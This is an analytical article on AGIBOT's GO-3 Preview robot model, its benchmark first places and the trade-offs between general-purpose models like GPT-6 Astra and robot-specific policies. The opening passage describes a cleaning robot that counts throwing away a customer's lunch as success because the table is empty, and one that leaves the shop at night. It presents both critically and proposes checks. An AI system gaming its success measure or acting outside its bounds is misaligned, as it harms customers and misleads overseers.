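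The cleaning robot's mistake with the customer's food shows how this could happen in a shop. If the system judges success by whether the table is empty, it would record throwing away a customer's lunch as a success. The nightly review might then store the robot's approach as a good strategy and pass it to every cleaning robot, though nothing suggests that AGIBOT's system did this. A customer's complaint would reveal the error only if somebody entered it into the record.

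Several research groups have proposed ways to prevent such mistakes. *ETA* (2026) argues that an agent should validate each update before it affects future behaviour. *RegenHarness* (Wang, Jie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that a robot can easily confuse: the model's proposal to act, the controller's signal that the movement has ended, and proof that the task is complete. An arm may stop moving without having hung up the goods. The system can revise its own settings but is not allowed to weaken the check that decides whether a task is complete.

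*What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* recommends testing saved versions of the skill library on tasks the system has never used to select its changes. For the hook strategy, this would mean comparing results with and without the new advice on hooks and goods from outside the five-day trial. A strategy that helped only on the original hook would then fail the test before it reached other robots.

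AGIBOT has at least one tool for such tests, a simulator called Genie Sim, which Xinzhiyuan reports it uses to rehearse behaviour before deployment. A simulator can show whether the left arm will hit the shelf on its way to the hook, but it is less suited to deciding whether a sandwich is rubbish, because that depends on how real customers behave. It is unclear whether each strategy from the nightly review goes through the simulator before the robots use it the next morning.

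Retrained models need stricter tests than stored strategies do. An engineer can read a stored strategy, such as a sentence about wrist cameras, and delete it if it is wrong. Retraining changes parameters that affect many movements at once, so a model that has become better at hooks may have become worse at pouring coffee. In the CEL experiments, training with only four robots made the phone-packing policy much worse. A company that sent out new models overnight without testing them on the old tasks could make the robots in every shop worse.

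Some limits should not depend on learning. A fixed boundary in the navigation software could keep a cleaning robot inside the shop, whatever its planner decides to do about a full bin. The robot left the shop at night, so AGIBOT either had no such boundary or had one that did not work. Limits on speed and force near people should also be fixed, because customers' safety should not depend on the robot having already learned from an accident.

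## Judging the first places on RoboDojo, RoboTwin and RoboColiseum

AGIBOT's three first places come from benchmarks of very different difficulty, and AGIBOT probably has a part in running one of them. NetEase adds that GO-3 Preview beat GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, on RoboDojo. Leiphone reports the rankings without scores. No score for GO-3 Preview is available for any of the three benchmarks, so its lead over the runner-up is unknown, and so is its rank today. Earlier results at least show roughly what it had to beat:

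| Benchmark | Tasks | GO-3 Preview's score | A strong earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo | 42 simulated, 18 on real robots | Unknown | 28.97 out of 100 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 50 simulated | Unknown | 91.8% success (Fast-WAM, 2026) |
| RoboColiseum | 78 simulated | Unknown | 0.7754 out of 1 (Paimon, October 2026) |

### RoboDojo

On RoboDojo, even the leading models fail most of the time. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDojo*, describe a benchmark that researchers from 18 universities developed and that AI MMLab Club, a non-profit foundation, maintains. Its rules bar companies from sponsoring, funding or operating the official evaluation, so AGIBOT has no formal part in it. (The University of Hong Kong helped to create both RoboDojo and RoboTwin, and it also worked with AGIBOT on AgiBot World. That is a fairly distant connection.)

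The simulated tasks use two ARX X5 robot arms, which are not AGIBOT's, mounted 60 centimetres apart. They fall into five dimensions:

| Dimension | Tasks | What the robot has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 12 | Do a familiar job with new objects, lighting and backgrounds, and up to 25 pieces of clutter |
| Memory | 6 | Use something it saw earlier, such as an object that has since disappeared on a conveyor belt |
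| Long-horizon | 8 | Complete many dependent steps, such as sorting objects that one arm may have to pass to the other |
| Precision | 8 | Work to tight tolerances, such as putting tubes into narrow holes |
| Open | 8 | Follow new instructions that need familiar skills |

Each of RoboDojo's 42 tasks has 50 trials, for a total of 2,100. The success rate counts only trials in which the robot finishes the task, while the Score, out of 100, also gives credit for partial progress. Both are averages over the five dimensions, not over individual tasks. Since there are half as many memory tasks as generalization tasks, each memory task affects the final result twice as much as each generalization task.

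Entrants receive 100 demonstrations for each of 34 tasks, plus 100 recordings of simple picking and placing in varied scenes. These 3,500 recordings total 20.66 hours. The eight Open tasks have no demonstrations.

In an official run, the policy can stay on the entrant's own server. RoboDojo's software sends the policy camera images and carries out the actions it returns. The main test scenes are public, so a team could tune its model to them. To catch this, RoboDojo also tests each model on hidden layouts, but those results don't count towards the score.

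To be verified on RoboDojo, an entry needs results over three random seeds, and the entrant must release the tested checkpoint (the model's trained parameters), code and settings. RoboDojo lists other results separately. AGIBOT announced its first place in October but promised the full open-source release by the end of the year. Its entry could not yet have been verified unless AGIBOT had already released the tested checkpoint through RoboDojo or the rules had changed since July.

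It is also unclear whether AGIBOT led RoboDojo's simulated ranking or its real-robot one. According to Leiphone, Yao Maoqing said the three rankings had recently been used to assess GPT-6. GPT-6 Astra's RoboDojo ranking was based on the simulated tasks, so AGIBOT probably meant the simulated ranking.

### GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo

When Chen and colleagues froze the simulation ranking on 3 July 2026, the best of 30 policies, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, had a Score of 13.07 and a success rate of 8.80%. Human experts who steered the simulated robot with virtual-reality equipment reached a Score of 80.42 and succeeded 76.03% of the time. AGIBOT's GO-1 ranked 21st, with a Score of 0.99 and a success rate of 0.53%.

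GO-1's result is weak evidence about GO-3 Preview, because models in this field can improve greatly from one version to the next. DM0 scored 0.45 in July. By 10 September, DM0.5, which seems from its name to be a later version, led the public policies with 24.90.

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three general models on the same tasks. Several of the researchers belong to the RoboDojo team.

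| Model | Score | Success rate | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.97 | 22.48% | 2,100 |
| DM0.5 (best public policy) | 24.90 | 19.34% | probably 6,300 |
| DeepSeek-Flash | 2.99 | 1.92% | 420 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.13 | 0.88% | 2,100 |

If NetEase's comparison refers to this run, GO-3 Preview scored more than 28.97.

Astra was not trained on the benchmark's demonstrations. At each turn it received three camera images, the robot's state and a text record of its earlier moves, then chose target positions for the grippers. Conventional software planned the path to each target. The model ran at medium reasoning effort, with up to 100 calls per trial.

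It also had some help that the policies did not get. Its instructions described each task and its scoring stages, using text drawn from RoboDojo's documentation, but did not give a sequence of actions. They also included advice to use an idle wrist camera to inspect the work area. The policies had 100 demonstrations of most of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups were scored under the same system but had different information.

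GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash used the same interface as Astra and almost always failed. The interface and the additional text alone therefore can't explain Astra's result, though a weaker model might have been unable to use them.

### Reading a three-point lead

Astra's success rate is 3.14 percentage points higher than DM0.5's. Whether luck could explain the gap depends on the number of trials. Astra's figures come from one run of the benchmark, while DM0.5's very probably come from the three runs that RoboDojo's rules require. DM0.5's success rate on memory tasks was 47.44%, which matches 427 successes in 900 trials but is impossible with the 300 trials of a single run.

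| Dimension | Astra | Trials | DM0.5 | Trials | Astra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 30.50% | 600 | 10.95% | 1,800 | +19.55 |
| Memory | 38.67% | 300 | 47.44% | 900 | −8.77 |
| Long-horizon | 8.25% | 400 | 19.50% | 1,200 | −11.25 |
| Precision | 4.00% | 400 | 16.75% | 1,200 | −12.75 |
| Open | 31.00% | 400 | 2.08% | 1,200 | +28.92 |
| Average | 22.48% | 2,100 | 19.34% | 6,300 | +3.14 |

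The standard error measures how much an average would typically vary if someone repeated the trials. For an average of five success rates p, each from n trials, it is:

standard error = (1/5) · √( sum of p(1 − p)/n over the five dimensions )

This gives 0.89 points for Astra and 0.49 for DM0.5. The standard error of the difference is:

√( 0.89² + 0.49² ) ≈ 1.0 point

The lead is about three times as large. Chance alone would give either model a lead this large about one time in 500, so Astra almost certainly does better than DM0.5 on this set of tasks with these weights. The 95% interval for the lead is about 1.2 to 5.1 points.

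The order depends heavily on how the dimensions are weighted, however. DM0.5 did better in three of the five, and without the Open tasks it would lead with an average of 23.7% to Astra's 20.4%. The gaps are even wider on single tasks. Astra succeeded in 60% of trials at a pushing task where no public policy got above 0.7%, but it never inserted the tubes, which DM0.5 did in 59.3% of trials. More trials could not settle which model is better in general, because that depends on which tasks a buyer cares about.

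By the same calculation, with 6,300 trials and results as varied as DM0.5's, GO-3 Preview would need a success rate of about 24.5% for its lead over Astra to be clearly more than luck. It may well have reached that, but it could also have ranked first with 22.6%.

NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* warns that most robot benchmarks run too few trials to tell two policies apart. RoboDojo's real-robot test has this problem. Each policy gets 180 trials. In July the leader, π0.5, succeeded in 23 and the runner-up, InternVLA-A1, in 13. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least that large would still arise by chance about 8% of the time.

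### RoboTwin

NetEase does not say which version of RoboTwin AGIBOT used, but it was most likely RoboTwin 2.0. AGIBOT is not one of the sixteen organisations behind *RoboTwin 2.0* (2025), which include Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the University of Hong Kong, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the company D-Robotics.

The benchmark has 50 tasks for simulated two-armed robots and uses a library of 731 objects in 147 categories. In the easy setting, the robot works at a clean table. In the hard setting, the clutter, lighting, background and table height change from trial to trial. The usual measure is the percentage of trials in which the robot completes the task.

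RoboTwin can also generate demonstrations automatically, which makes results on the hard setting difficult to interpret. The hard setting tests how well a policy handles unfamiliar surroundings if it has trained only on clean tables, but it contains little that is new to a policy trained on thousands of randomised scenes from the same generator. Fast-WAM, the model that skips video prediction when it runs, trained on 25,000 randomised demonstrations, an average of 500 per task, before it reached 91.8%.

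On RoboDojo, Fast-WAM succeeded in only 2.03% of trials. It scored far higher on RoboTwin, partly because RoboDojo supplies less training data, at 100 demonstrations per task. RoboDojo's tasks are also harder, with memory tests, tight tolerances and up to 25 pieces of clutter, compared with at most 10 in RoboTwin. A high RoboTwin score is therefore a poor guide to how a model will do on a harder test with less data.

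High scores also leave little room for a meaningful lead. If two models each succeed about 92% of the time over 100 trials on each of 50 tasks, their scores would have to differ by about 1.1 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. A half-point lead would therefore give a buyer almost no reason to prefer the first-place model.

Yuan and colleagues measured Fast-WAM's result themselves. It is unclear who tested GO-3 Preview, how many demonstrations it was trained on, and whether it led in the easy setting, the hard setting or the average of both. These gaps make the RoboTwin result the least informative of the three.

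### RoboColiseum

RoboColiseum opened on 14 August 2026, eleven weeks before AGIBOT announced its first place there. Machine Heart's *对决RoboColiseum！GPT、Claude、Gemini机器人能力PK，险胜之后还有黑马* (2026) reports that more than 100 teams used it between its earlier trial phase and late October. All of RoboColiseum's scored tasks are simulated. *RoboColosseum* (2026), despite its similar name, is a separate benchmark that tests policies on real robots.

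AGIBOT very probably has a part in RoboColiseum. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the platform's report on general models, lists Maoqing Yao as a corresponding author. The AGIBOT co-president who announced GO-3 Preview's first place has the same name. The report lists no affiliations, so these could be two different people, but that is unlikely. The report's additional demonstrations also use robots called G1 and G2, names that AGIBOT uses for its robots. None of this makes the ranking wrong, but if AGIBOT helps run the benchmark, its first place there needs outside confirmation more than its first place on RoboDojo does.

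The benchmark has four tracks. In Instruction Following, the robot must choose objects by properties such as colour, number or common-sense use. Spatial Reasoning covers positions, ordering and stacking, and General Manipulation includes pouring, scooping and opening doors. Robustness repeats the instruction tasks with changed lighting, camera positions, image quality, wording or starting posture.

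Each task consists of smaller steps, and its score is the average over those steps. The track score is the average of its tasks, and the overall scores match a simple average of the four tracks. For Paimon, the leader in October:

(0.8961 + 0.6791 + 0.6613 + 0.8653) / 4 ≈ 0.775

Because Robustness reuses the instruction tasks, the same ten tasks determine half of the overall score. They probably also make up most of the 78 tasks that Machine Heart reports for the benchmark. The first three tracks have 10, 8 and 10 tasks, and repeating the ten instruction tasks under five kinds of disturbance would add the other 50.

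| Model | Overall | Instruction Following | Spatial Reasoning | General Manipulation | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paimon | 0.7754 | 0.8961 | 0.6791 | 0.6613 | 0.8653 |
| HiDream-O1-Embodied | 0.7692 | 0.8913 | 0.7437 | 0.6442 | 0.7978 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.7628 | 0.9660 | 0.8250 | 0.4670 | 0.7930 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.7599 | 0.9935 | 0.7833 | 0.4586 | 0.8042 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.7091 | 0.9550 | 0.7771 | 0.4001 | 0.7040 |
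| DM0.5 | 0.7076 | 0.8444 | 0.6146 | 0.6370 | 0.7344 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.6686 | 0.8589 | 0.6938 | 0.3879 | 0.7336 |
| GigaBrain-0.7 | 0.6504 | 0.8166 | 0.4729 | 0.6320 | 0.6800 |

RoboColiseum published this ranking on 20 October, and GO-3 Preview is not in it. If AGIBOT's first place nine days later was for the overall score, and Paimon's entry was still in the ranking, GO-3 Preview scored more than 0.7754.

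Paimon's lead depends on the Robustness track. Without that track, HiDream-O1-Embodied would be first with 0.760, Opus second with 0.753 and Paimon third with 0.746. The lead is also very small, at 0.0062. If every trial were scored as either a success or a failure, each model would need about 35,000 independent trials to establish such a difference. Partial credit and testing both models on the same scenes reduce that number, but the benchmark is still unlikely to be large enough to separate its top two. Huang and colleagues tested each general model once per scene, so the gap of 0.0029 between Opus and Astra is even weaker evidence of a real difference.

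The general models all received the same scenes, the original instructions and the same control software, Agent2Act. They could also request simulated depth measurements, which Astra did not have on RoboDojo. Three of the models ran at high reasoning effort, but Argon ran at medium because it responded too slowly at high for a large test. The policies kept their own training and control systems, so the ranking compares whole systems and doesn't show which model would be best with equal training.

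All four general models did far worse than the policies at General Manipulation. At continuous sorting, for example, none scored above 0.07. They also scored zero at stacking bowls, a Spatial Reasoning task, mostly because they kept failing to grasp the rim until they ran out of steps. Disturbing the cameras with lost frames, a partly covered lens and image noise hurt Sol most. Its score on the instruction tasks fell from 0.96 to 0.18, while Opus's fell from 0.97 to 0.76.

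It is unclear how much RoboColiseum does to prevent tuning to its test scenes. Its own software scores the trials, so a model's output can't mark a failed task as complete, but Huang and colleagues describe no hidden layouts like RoboDojo's.

### Training for the test

It is fair for a team to fine-tune its model on a benchmark's demonstrations. RoboDojo supplies them for this purpose, and a company that buys a robot will often fine-tune its model too. Learning 34 tasks from 100 demonstrations each is useful, and a first place is decent evidence that a model does this better than its rivals. Entrants start from very different models, so the advantage may come from the architecture, the pre-training or the engineers who did the tuning.

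GO-3 Preview very probably needed such training for RoboDojo, because AGIBOT makes none of the benchmark's robots. A public checkpoint of *DreamZero* was adapted in this way. The original model had learned to control AGIBOT's G1, which has seven joints in each arm. The ARX X5 has six, so engineers locked the third joint and trained the model for three passes over RoboDojo's recordings. The training error fell from 0.42 to 0.09, but error on recorded movements does not measure how often the robot completes a task.

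AGIBOT's larger claim is that the model can do hundreds of tasks out of the box, and fine-tuned results are weak evidence for that. On RoboDojo, the Open tasks come closest to testing that claim. None of the nine best policies in September succeeded in more than 4.25% of Open trials, compared with Astra's 31%. GO-3 Preview could lead the overall ranking and still fail at almost every new instruction, so its result on the Open tasks would be more useful to a buyer than its rank.

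The generalization tasks offer an outside comparison for AGIBOT's own zero-shot tests, which also used new rooms and objects. Half of the trials change the standard scene. In July, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA scored 21.98 in standard scenes and 1.57 in changed ones. Spatial Forcing, a version of π0.5 with additional training in three-dimensional space, scored 21.25 in standard scenes and 6.98 in changed ones. GO-1 fell from 3.16 to 0.01. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA was first overall, but a customer with an unfamiliar shop would prefer Spatial Forcing.

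*RoboColosseum* deals with this by running two tracks, one for policies without task-specific training and one for policies adapted to the tasks under controlled conditions. The benchmarks AGIBOT cites either combine the two kinds of ability in one ranking or leave the training to each entrant.

### Simulated results and real robots

A simulator has to approximate friction, slipping and the way soft objects bend. Chen and colleagues concede that simulation cannot fully reproduce contact, motor errors or noisy camera images. Simulation can make a task easier, since a simulated gripper might hold a cup that would slip in reality, but it can also make a task harder. RoboDojo's human experts succeeded 76% of the time in simulation and 100% on the real-robot tasks, though the tasks were different and the virtual-reality controls may have been awkward.

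RoboDojo addresses this objection with a second test, which has 18 tasks on three types of two-armed robot: ARX X5, Piper and Piper X. Before each trial, an operator lays a transparent image of the planned scene over the live camera picture and moves the objects until the two match. Three people then score each recording without knowing which policy produced it, and RoboDojo publishes the videos so that others can challenge the scores.

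Ten policies were in both of the July rankings, which allows a rough check of how well simulation predicts real results. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.58, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. π0.5 was first of the ten in both rankings, and the same two policies were at the bottom. But InternVLA-A1 was eighth in simulation and second on real robots, while StarVLA-α fell from fourth to eighth. With only ten policies, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, almost one time in ten.

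The simulated and real tests might agree better if they used the same tasks. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose different ones, and say that the real tasks are not meant to measure transfer from simulation. NVIDIA reports stronger agreement for another simulated benchmark, whose rankings correlate strongly with those of RoboArena, where volunteers compare policies on real robots. Good simulation can evidently predict which policy will do better on real robots, but this has to be checked for each benchmark. Similar evidence for RoboColiseum would be particularly useful.

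Even a reliable ranking is a poor guide to how often the robot will succeed. π0.5 led the July real-robot ranking with a success rate of 12.8%, which would be too low to be useful in a shop.

Reports on GPT-6 Astra give some idea of what carries over to real robots. Through Agent2Act, it picked up cups and stacked blocks with a real ARX Lift2, though slowly. It folded a towel only after the researchers added depth measurements, and Machine Heart notes that they had also changed some of the guidance. In hardware tests by Zhang and colleagues, unsafe actions damaged equipment, a problem that simulated scores don't measure.

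### How long a first place lasts

RoboDojo had at least four leaders in four months. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA was first in early July. On 25 August, Hualong's *全球机器人“全科考试”放榜 两江新区这家企业拿下第一* (2026) reported that a company from Chongqing was first. DM0.5 was the best public policy on 10 September, and Simate led by the end of that month, according to Gasgoo's *GenRobot Helps Simate Top the RoboDojo Embodied Intelligence Evaluation Leaderboard* (2026). AGIBOT announced its own first place on 29 October. The best policy's Score nearly doubled between July and September.

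Scores on RoboColiseum rose just as quickly. HiDream-O1-Embodied led the robustness list in September with 0.692. By 20 October it had reached 0.7978 and Paimon 0.8653. A score of 0.692 would then have ranked above only one of the eight models in the table.

Some of this is real progress, and some may come from teams getting better at the test. Simate reached the top with an automated research system that worked alongside its engineers. If such a system can try many variants on public test scenes, it will eventually find changes that help only on those scenes, which is why RoboDojo has hidden layouts.

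Rankings can also suffer when teams don't finish their assigned comparisons. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, on the robotics blog itcanthink, says that some teams volunteered to judge policies for RoboArena but often did not complete the comparisons they were given. RoboArena now marks models with few results.

AGIBOT's result would stay useful for longer than its ranking if the company released the GO-3 Preview checkpoint. Other researchers could then test a model with a known date and training set on new layouts, and compare it with whichever model ranks first by then.

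## Choosing between a robot model and a general-purpose model

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, eight weeks before AGIBOT presented GO-3 Preview. Within days, users were posting videos of Astra moving robot arms, and that month it outscored every public policy on RoboDojo's simulated tasks. Robot makers began to ask whether their own models were still worth developing. In *Astra上线近90天后，机器人“大脑”企业心态变了*, Hu Shujuan (2026) reports how Wang Hao, chief technology officer of the Chinese company X Square Robot, saw the industry at the end of November. Some companies had given up on their own models and planned to deploy general ones. Others, mostly developers of large models, expected that adding enough robot data to a general model would be enough. Wang's company expects progress to take much longer.

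### How a general model moves a robot

Language models have planned tasks for robots since 2022. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes Google's SayCan, which could work out that cleaning up a spill starts with fetching a rag but needed separate software to move the arm. Astra can both plan the task and choose the robot's movements.

Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, gave Astra five tools. Observe returns camera images and the robot's position, Reference supplies an optional demonstration, Act moves the arms, Status checks whether the task is complete, and Finish ends the attempt. For each arm, an Act command contains a shift Δp in metres, a rotation Δq, a gripper opening and a limit on the number of control steps. The controller computes the target from the gripper's current position p and orientation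 q:

p_goal = p_start + Δp

q_goal = Δq ⊗ q_start

The symbol ⊗ means combining two rotations. If the gripper is 20 centimetres short of a cup and 5 centimetres too high, Astra might output the movement Δp = (0.20, 0, −0.05). After each movement, Astra receives new images and the remaining error.

A general model can also write a program that controls the robot. In NVIDIA's ASPIRE framework, for example, an agent runs its program, searches the recording for the cause of a failure and edits the code. With Astra, ASPIRE completed 99% of trials on 80 simulated tasks, according to QbitAI's *英伟达开源机器人Harness！接入GPT-6 Astra一夜刷爆所有基准* (2026). The general model can instead run a trained policy for a few seconds, check the result and decide what to do next.

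Astra seems to be good mainly at choosing where the gripper should go. *Embo-Harness* (2026) compared having Astra set a target position several frames ahead with having it generate a separate action for every frame, and Astra succeeded substantially less often with the second method.

### Yao's argument about speed, cost and precision

Yao Maoqing argues that general models respond too slowly, cost too much to run and fail at fine work that depends on force or touch. Factories need fast, precise movements, so Yao thinks they still need robot-specific models. He does acknowledge Astra's strengths, and Shen reports in *GPT-6 Astra来了，稚晖君为什么说本体越来越重要?* that he cited an NVIDIA test in which Astra succeeded 66.3% of the time across 120 simulated tasks.

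The available figures support the claim about speed. In NVIDIA's test, Astra took 18.56 seconds on average to choose one movement, while π0.5 took tens of milliseconds, according to Dingjiao One's *具身智能，变天了* (2026). AGIBOT's robots at the electronics manufacturer Longcheer handle one item every 22.5 seconds, as Leiphone reports, so one call to Astra would take most of the cycle. A loading job at BMW allows 37 seconds, about as long as two calls take.

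Peng Zhihui said that Astra can take from ten-odd minutes to half an hour to do a simple task. In *RoboARCade* (2026), a simulated benchmark, Astra's successful trials averaged 66 arm commands at 0.62 minutes each, or about 41 minutes.

The cost varies by a factor of more than 100. The lowest figure comes from *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), which tested Astra on RoboMME, a set of simulated tasks that require a robot to remember what it saw earlier.

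| Test | Astra's role | Success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMME | Moves the gripper directly | 92.1% | $0.42 |
| NVIDIA | Moves the gripper directly | 66.3% | $1.96 |
| NVIDIA | Plans while a robot policy moves the arm | Not given | $17.72 |
| NVIDIA | Adjusts its approach using its interaction history | Not given | $36.40 |
| RoboARCade | Controls the arm through tools | 53.5% | About $52 |

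The RoboMME and RoboARCade figures divide the total cost of all trials, including failed ones, by the number of successful trials. NVIDIA's may exclude failed trials. Much of the difference comes from how often Astra pauses to reason and how much history it reprocesses each time.

At Longcheer's pace of 160 items an hour, even the RoboMME cost would come to $67 an hour, and NVIDIA's lowest figure to $314. Yao is therefore right about fast, repetitive work. For a job done five times a day, 42 cents or even two dollars each time may be acceptable.

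The evidence on precision is more mixed. Shuzhi Qianxian's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) reports a test in which Astra put blocks into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece in only two. Zhou and colleagues designed simulated tasks that need exact alignment and combined turning and sliding, and Astra completed 11.1% of them. Yao reports a success rate of practically zero on fast, fine work with force feedback, based on internal AGIBOT tests.

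Better tools can reduce this weakness without retraining Astra. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), a redesigned set of tools raised Astra's success at fastening simulated screws from 16% to 66%, compared with 48% for the best public robot policy. Across the benchmark, Astra succeeded more often and used 65% fewer tokens, the units of text and image data that OpenAI charges for. Some of Astra's failures at precise work evidently came from the way engineers had connected it to the robot.

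The launch coverage gives no response time or running cost for GO-3 Preview. Shen describes it as the largest robot model any company had announced by then, so a buyer should ask for both figures.

### Peng's two futures

Peng's argument is mainly about which robot makers will have an advantage. In one future, general models learn to control robots well and everyone can use them. Companies then compete to build reliable robots that run these models at the lowest cost, which favours large manufacturers. In the other, each kind of work still needs its own model. The training data comes from robots at work, so companies with many robots on site again have the advantage.

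The rise of Unitree, one of AGIBOT's main Chinese rivals, fits the first future. Its robots painted and played Go under Astra's control without training for those tasks. Its shares rose by more than 70% in the last two weeks of October, and Dingjiao One attributes much of this to Astra. But Peng's argument depends on general models being available to everyone on similar terms. OpenAI, which announced a robotics team in June 2026, could charge enough for access to keep much of the profit, or favour its own robots.

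For the second future, the CEL experiments support the idea that a company's own robots can supply valuable training data. However, a company can also buy data without making robots. Dingjiao One cites an estimate by the bank Nomura that OpenAI bought about 10 million hours of robot-related data in the year to September 2026, roughly 70% of the supply on the American market. That is more than 300 times the 30,000 hours in GE-Act 2.0's last training stage. But the purchased data probably includes few failures from AGIBOT's own factory sites, and those failures may be more useful for AGIBOT's customers.

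Both of Peng's predictions support making robots, but only the second supports making GO-3. If the first came true, AGIBOT could install someone else's model. Peng still considers an in-house model essential, because a company without one risks being replaced by manufacturers that have their own. AGIBOT is also hedging. Shen reports that the company has built a self-improving system for robot motion on top of Astra.

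### The case for relying on general models

General models are improving so quickly that any comparison from September looks out of date. The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks with real two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each task. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time. QbitAI's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2% two months later. With 480 attempts per model, that gain is too large to be explained by chance. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, thinks GPT-7 may largely solve robot intelligence in 2027.

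General-purpose models already handle some tasks better than policies trained for them. On RoboMME, Astra moved the gripper itself and completed 737 of 800 trials (92.1%), while the top trained policy on the public ranking succeeded in 60.8%. Another system used Astra only to plan, left the movement to a robot policy, and succeeded in 79.1%. The two Astra systems differ in other ways too, but adding a robot policy does not always help.

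If Astra is mainly good at choosing targets, a robot might need only conventional motion software alongside it. That setup would suit jobs like moving boxes, where the path between two positions hardly matters, but it would be less suitable for contact work such as inserting a plug, which can jam in the seconds before Astra receives its next image.

Language models still get uneven results when controlling a simulated humanoid. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) let each model practise every task five times and keep its notes and code. GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded in 61 of 100 new trials, with perfect results on a toy piano, an abacus and a conveyor job. But all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 trials, and none put any laundry in the washing machine.

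Delay may also become less of a problem. Peng himself lists possible remedies: dividing the work between layers, training smaller models to imitate large ones, and reusing earlier computations. *ScaleVLA* (2026) instead builds a general model with 552 billion parameters into a robot policy. A smaller trained network turns the large model's internal features directly into movements, so the robot doesn't have to wait for the model to write out its reasoning.

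Hu Shujuan's *GPT-6 Astra降维打击具身智能？* (2026) reports that Wang Qian, X Square's chief executive, doubts that general-purpose models will ever run on robots at a reasonable speed and expects robots to keep needing specialised models. A robot that depends on a cloud model also needs a local backup in case the connection fails.

### A general model that plans and a robot model that acts

In a combined system, the general model selects, for example, which cup to take, and a policy or world-action model controls the robot's movements. AGIBOT favours this division, and Genie Master already passes planned steps to an action model. Using a general model as the planner could also compensate for GE-Act 2.0's difficulty with instructions like "second from the left".

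*Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (Yifei Yao, Yude Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested the combination on 26 simulated household, shop and factory tasks. Astra could move the robot itself or hand control to a trained model for a limited number of steps. Before the test, Astra received a description of one demonstration of each task. Every system ran the same 510 trials.

| System | Success |
|---|---|
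| π0.5 alone | 41.4% |
| Astra alone | 46.7% |
| InternW0-Δ, a world-action model, alone | 49.2% |
| Astra with π0.5 | 53.0% |
| Astra with InternW0-Δ | 56.0% |
| OpenWAM-α, another world-action model, alone | 55.3% |

Astra and InternW0-Δ together scored 6.8 points higher than InternW0-Δ alone, and the difference is probably not due to chance. However, OpenWAM-α did almost as well without Astra, so a buyer might get the same benefit from a better robot model. On tasks that needed high precision and contact, Astra alone succeeded 11.3% of the time, and the combination did not solve them either.

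Handing over the movements to a robot model cut Astra's token cost per success by more than half. But in NVIDIA's test, planning for a policy cost nine times as much as direct control, and used 11 million tokens per success compared with 160,000. A combined system saves money only if the planner uses few tokens while the policy controls the robot.

Astra also coordinated poorly with the trained models. It often called them for tasks they could rarely do. The trained models received the instruction for the whole task, even when Astra called them for only the next step. When Astra took back control, it often failed to keep the gripper closed, so the robot dropped the object.

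*AR-WAM* (Jiang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the planner a more exact way to pass a step to the model that moves the robot. The planner draws a box around the target in the camera image and selects a skill, such as "pick" or "place". A world-action model with 0.5 billion parameters then computes the movement in 14.1 milliseconds. It returns control to the planner when the gripper opens or closes, the arm has moved a set distance or a set time has passed. The planner then checks the new image and can retry a failed grasp. With identical training, boxes worked better than written instructions. The model succeeded in 85.7% of RoboTwin trials, averaged over clean and randomised scenes.

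*EmboEagle* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) trains a small network to decide when to call the planner. The researchers first had a vision-language model check the robot after every chunk of actions, and recorded when it changed the plan or stepped in to help. The network then learned to predict those moments from changes in the world-action model's internal features. On nine simulated two-armed tasks that require memory, it cut calls to the planner by 74.2%, while success fell from 93.7% to 91.3%. If each check took 13 seconds and a job had 100 chunks, waiting time would fall from about 22 minutes to under six. EmboEagle also records which object each hand is holding and keeps that gripper closed when the policy resumes, which should prevent many of the dropped objects seen on EBench.

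Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Action Models*, put the planning inside the robot model. Their model, AW-0, writes a short program for the next step while it predicts the video and the actions. The robot normally doesn't run the program, which only guides its movements. On eight real-world tasks, with 48 trials each, AW-0 averaged 71.1% on a scale that gives partial credit, and the next-best model averaged 46.0%. In simulated scenes with unfamiliar lighting and clutter, AW-0 succeeded 20.6% of the time, compared with 27.7% for π0.5. Before training, general-purpose models wrote the programs that AW-0 learned from, so their slowness didn't delay the robot.

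### When each choice makes sense

A general-purpose model alone is reasonable for jobs that are rare or change often, if the objects stay still while the model computes its next action and a mistake does little harm. One example is sorting a few returned goods after closing time. The buyer doesn't have to pay for collecting demonstrations, and each new version of the model may improve the robot without further work.

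A robot-specific model makes more sense when the same job recurs thousands of times, the cycle lasts seconds or the hand has to react to contact. Suppose, for illustration, that collecting demonstrations and training a policy costs $20,000 and running it costs almost nothing. At $1.96 per success, Astra would become more expensive after about 10,200 jobs. A coffee robot making 147 cups a day would reach that number in ten weeks, and a production line at Longcheer's pace would reach it in 64 hours.

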